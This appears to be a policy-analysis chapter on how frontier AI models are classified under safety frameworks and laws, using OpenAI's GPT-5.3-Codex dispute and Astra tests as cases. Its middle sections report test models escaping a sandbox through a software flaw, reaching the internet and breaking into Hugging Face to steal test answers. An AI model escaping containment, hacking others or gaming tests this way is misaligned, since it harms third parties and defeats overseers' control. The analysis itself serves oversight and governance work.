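Many countries' tax laws let the authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly let a regulator treat a model as above a compute threshold if its developer designed it to fall just below. But the regulator would struggle to prove that intent, because developers have a financial reason to train efficiently regardless of the law. A broad clause might also worry honest developers who had found a way to train with less compute.

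Narrower clauses specify what to count. For example, the EU's cumulative count prevents a developer from splitting one large effort into several small ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes also adjusting the total for compute that a developer saved, so that a distilled model could count as having used up to ten times its actual compute. Wren's 5.4 × 10^24 operations would then count as up to 5.4 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold.

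The estimated savings are too uncertain for this adjustment to work well near a threshold. If a developer expanded a small model into a larger one with a total of 5 × 10^24 operations, the adjusted figure would be 6.3 × 10^24 with a 20% saving but 2.1 × 10^25 with a 76% saving. The model's classification would depend on which estimate the regulator chose.

Computation used to generate answers needs a different approach, because the user may decide how much to use after training ends. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control this computation. Commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but none would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Rules on this computation would also do little about open-weight models on private computers.

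The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. This avoids most of these problems, because the Commission doesn't have to prove why the developer used less compute or calculate how much it saved. A developer that cuts training compute but keeps the capability could still face the full duties. This discourages avoidance only if developers believe the Commission will find such models and use its power.

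## Who decides when a classification is disputed?

The company that built a model usually decides how to classify it, and outsiders have few ways to overrule that decision. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and may revise it. In 2026, critics twice challenged how OpenAI had applied its cyber thresholds, disputing what its models could do, what its framework meant and what the company had to do next.

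### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity when it released the model on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the cutoffs on all three of its main cyber evaluations. In one of these, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Outside testers at the security company Irregular found less ability, as the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, their test of multi-stage attacks.

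The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating in cyber but disputed what the rating required. It argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment in any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group alleged that the release had violated the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

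The disagreement was over whether the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Several parts of the framework are relevant to this question.

| Part of the framework | Content | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber | Misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
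| Risks of High cyber | A model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Method for choosing safeguards | OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a risk could arise in the planned deployment | OpenAI |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Midas Project, if taken literally |
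| Arguments a misalignment report can use | The model can't carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project |

OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the system card. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions. This is sensible, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research.

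The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The column of required safeguards contains no autonomy condition. The framework also allows OpenAI to argue in a misalignment report that a model lacks autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI should have made this argument in a report instead of using it as a reason not to write one. The entry on long-range autonomy is weaker support, because OpenAI labels it a "potential response" and, taken literally, it would also require a misalignment report for models that are High only in biology.

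Outside readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. Ten months before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

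Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the company had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the result. However, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy, which under the company's definition includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

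OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cyber because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had taken the precautionary approach to both capabilities, the misalignment safeguards would have applied on either reading.

The wording mattered because OpenAI did not have an adequate substitute. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing activity afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

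California's attorney general could have tested the allegation in court. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, so the Midas Project can't bring that claim itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion. When Nolan asked in February, the attorney general's office said it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

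### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. The models escaped from a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later.

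Several experts thought the research model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, at which the company promises in its framework to halt further development. Nolan (2026) quoted three of them in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*: Calvin, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. Wildeford said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

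A model can reach Critical by developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, which one incident could hardly show. Johnston acknowledged that the breach might not qualify, because it was unclear whether the models had found the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's kernel.

A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The experts had a better case here. The models had been trying to do well on a test, and no human told them to attack Hugging Face. The attack also seems to count as novel, because OpenAI gives the use of new zero-days as an example of a novel operation. It is unclear whether the targets were "hardened", because the framework doesn't define the term. OpenAI could say that Hugging Face's systems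 weren't hardened, but it would be awkward to say the same about its own locked-down test environment.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High, but it did not give a separate rating for the research model. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation. OpenAI had therefore not classified the research model as Critical, but the model may still have met the definition.

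### Did OpenAI halt development?

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that after the breach it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the time of the report.

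It is unclear whether this was the halt that the framework required. Some Astra training continued because it met the new security requirements, while many Astra workloads remained paused. Under the framework, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Writing those safeguards down would satisfy the literal wording of that provision but not the whole framework, which also requires the safeguards to be good enough during development.

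In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on the same day as the pauses, 11 days after failing to rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated back to 2023. OpenAI therefore had to work out the details of its strictest category when it already had a model that might belong there.

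The breach also made the February dispute look less like a technicality. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The framework's misalignment safeguards were meant for a very similar danger, a model that gets around OpenAI's controls. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked long-range autonomy, because they had worked on their own over a weekend. OpenAI could still say that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", but a model can escape from a test as easily as from everyday use.

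### The UK tests of Astra

The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, later tested the Astra models independently on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left any way to break in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports the results, which do not apply to the public versions because the Institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

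GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

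Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence about this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. But all 12 attempts were on the same simulated network, and the zero-day part of the Critical definition covers many real systems. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. The results fit the other part of the definition better, because the models had to find their own way through a well-protected network.

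Other tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's abilities have limits. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges on FrontierCyber. Irregular found that it succeeded on 39% of the challenges one level below, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, which is consistent with its High rating. It took part in the Hugging Face breach, but a more capable research model was working with it. The Institute did not report on that model, so the Institute's tests don't resolve the July dispute.

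The Institute published its findings three months after OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, and it agreed with the rating. A harder test of outside evaluation would be a case where a company chose a low rating and the Institute disagreed. The Institute could publish its evidence, but it couldn't change the classification under OpenAI's framework.

### Standards that companies write themselves

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises. Johnston told Nolan that a developer could adopt almost any safety plan and change it as needed, as long as the developer was honest and followed the plan. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and published the change with its reasons, the Midas Project would have had little basis for alleging a violation.

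A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law enforces. On 28 May, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met legal requirements, and it names this document as its framework under California's law. The new framework's highest cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development. By the time of the Hugging Face breach, that promise was in a different document, which OpenAI treated as going beyond what the law required.

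Anthropic also divides its commitments between two documents. According to Gallagher, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for each tier. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company has a legal reason to divide its commitments this way, because it could be penalised for breaking any specific promise in the enforceable document.

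More exact wording does not always prevent disputes. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The score and the cutoff were clear, so the dispute was about which models the limit covered. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A score that close to the limit raises the suspicion that someone aimed for it, but a single result isn't enough to show that.

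Disputes about facts are even harder for outsiders to settle, because the company has most of the evidence. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google could check this in its own records, but outsiders can only make inferences from dates and scores.

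Companies may also feel pressure to choose the lower classification. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing a threshold could force a slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers instead of models, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because he thinks technology changes too quickly for officials to write good technical standards. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. The company had to revise its own framework because its models had outgrown it, and a legislature would probably have taken longer. But this is mainly an argument for letting experts write the standards, not for having those experts work for the company that has to meet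 them.

### Who else could decide?

| Decider | Question it is best placed to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | What the model can do, especially before release | It benefits from a favourable answer |
| An outside auditor | Whether the evidence supports the rating and the company followed its framework | It may report long after the release |
| A regulator | What the company must do next | It needs expert staff and access to the evidence |
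| A security agency | Whether the model threatens national security | Outsiders may be unable to check its reasoning |
| A court | What the wording means | It is slow, and someone has to bring a case |

The company can act fastest. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the morning after forming it, while the Institute did not publish its findings until December. But one body, the Safety Advisory Group, performs several of OpenAI's internal checks. It recommends classifications and safeguards and settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model, though a board committee oversees the process. In February, the group was also among the experts who confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, that finding removed the need for extra safeguards.

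An auditor could have asked to see the evidence behind that finding. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but these would be a slow check, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in about nine months. An audit could still stop a company from repeating a doubtful interpretation with its next model.

Gallagher objects that auditing achieves little if the company's standards are weak, because a company can easily pass an audit against a vague framework. In American financial reporting, a separate body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the required outcomes and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. Competition could produce better methods, but developers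 might choose the most lenient body unless the government prevented it.

California's attorney general can only hold a company to its own framework, while the European Commission can demand more. The NSA classifies models by a secret standard. The British institute has less authority than the NSA, but it published its test conditions, including the fact that the safeguards were off.

Independent evaluators, courts and regulators could each decide part of a dispute. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an evaluator could have judged the model's autonomy before release, and a court could have decided later what the wording meant. A regulator would have been most useful after the Hugging Face breach, when someone had to decide how much of OpenAI's work should stop and when it could resume.

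### Courts and agency definitions

If Congress let a federal agency define a regulated category, a court would review the definition under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. That 2024 Supreme Court ruling ended Chevron deference, a 40-year-old rule that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they preferred another.

A dispute about the term "small electric motor" shows how much this could matter. Federal energy law defines the term partly by referring to a 1987 industry publication. In 2010, the Department of Energy set efficiency standards based on its own interpretation of that definition, and the manufacturers' trade association objected that it covered too many motors. A federal appeals court upheld the department's interpretation in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the interpretation was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, a court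 hearing a similar case has to decide for itself which interpretation is best. It can consider the agency's expertise but doesn't have to defer to it. The Supreme Court said the change alone would not invalidate earlier decisions based on *Chevron*.

Suppose Congress regulates models "equivalent to the most capable models", and an agency counts a model as equivalent if its average benchmark score is within five percentage points of the leader's. The agency includes a model called Heron because it is four points behind. Under the old rule, Heron's developer would have had to show that a five-point margin was unreasonable. Now it could win by persuading the court that "equivalent" is better read as requiring a smaller gap.

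If Congress had explicitly let the agency define "equivalent", the court would mainly ask whether the agency had stayed within the authority Congress gave it and explained its choice. Under *Loper Bright*, courts can also defer to agencies on facts. If the agency measured the gap at four points and the developer said it was six, the court would generally accept the agency's measurement if enough evidence supported it.

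The ruling concerns federal agencies, so it wouldn't govern how a Californian court reads OpenAI's framework. In contract cases, courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would have hurt OpenAI in February, since it wrote the text and called it ambiguous. But a framework isn't an ordinary contract, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring that the stricter reading apply until the company publishes an amendment.
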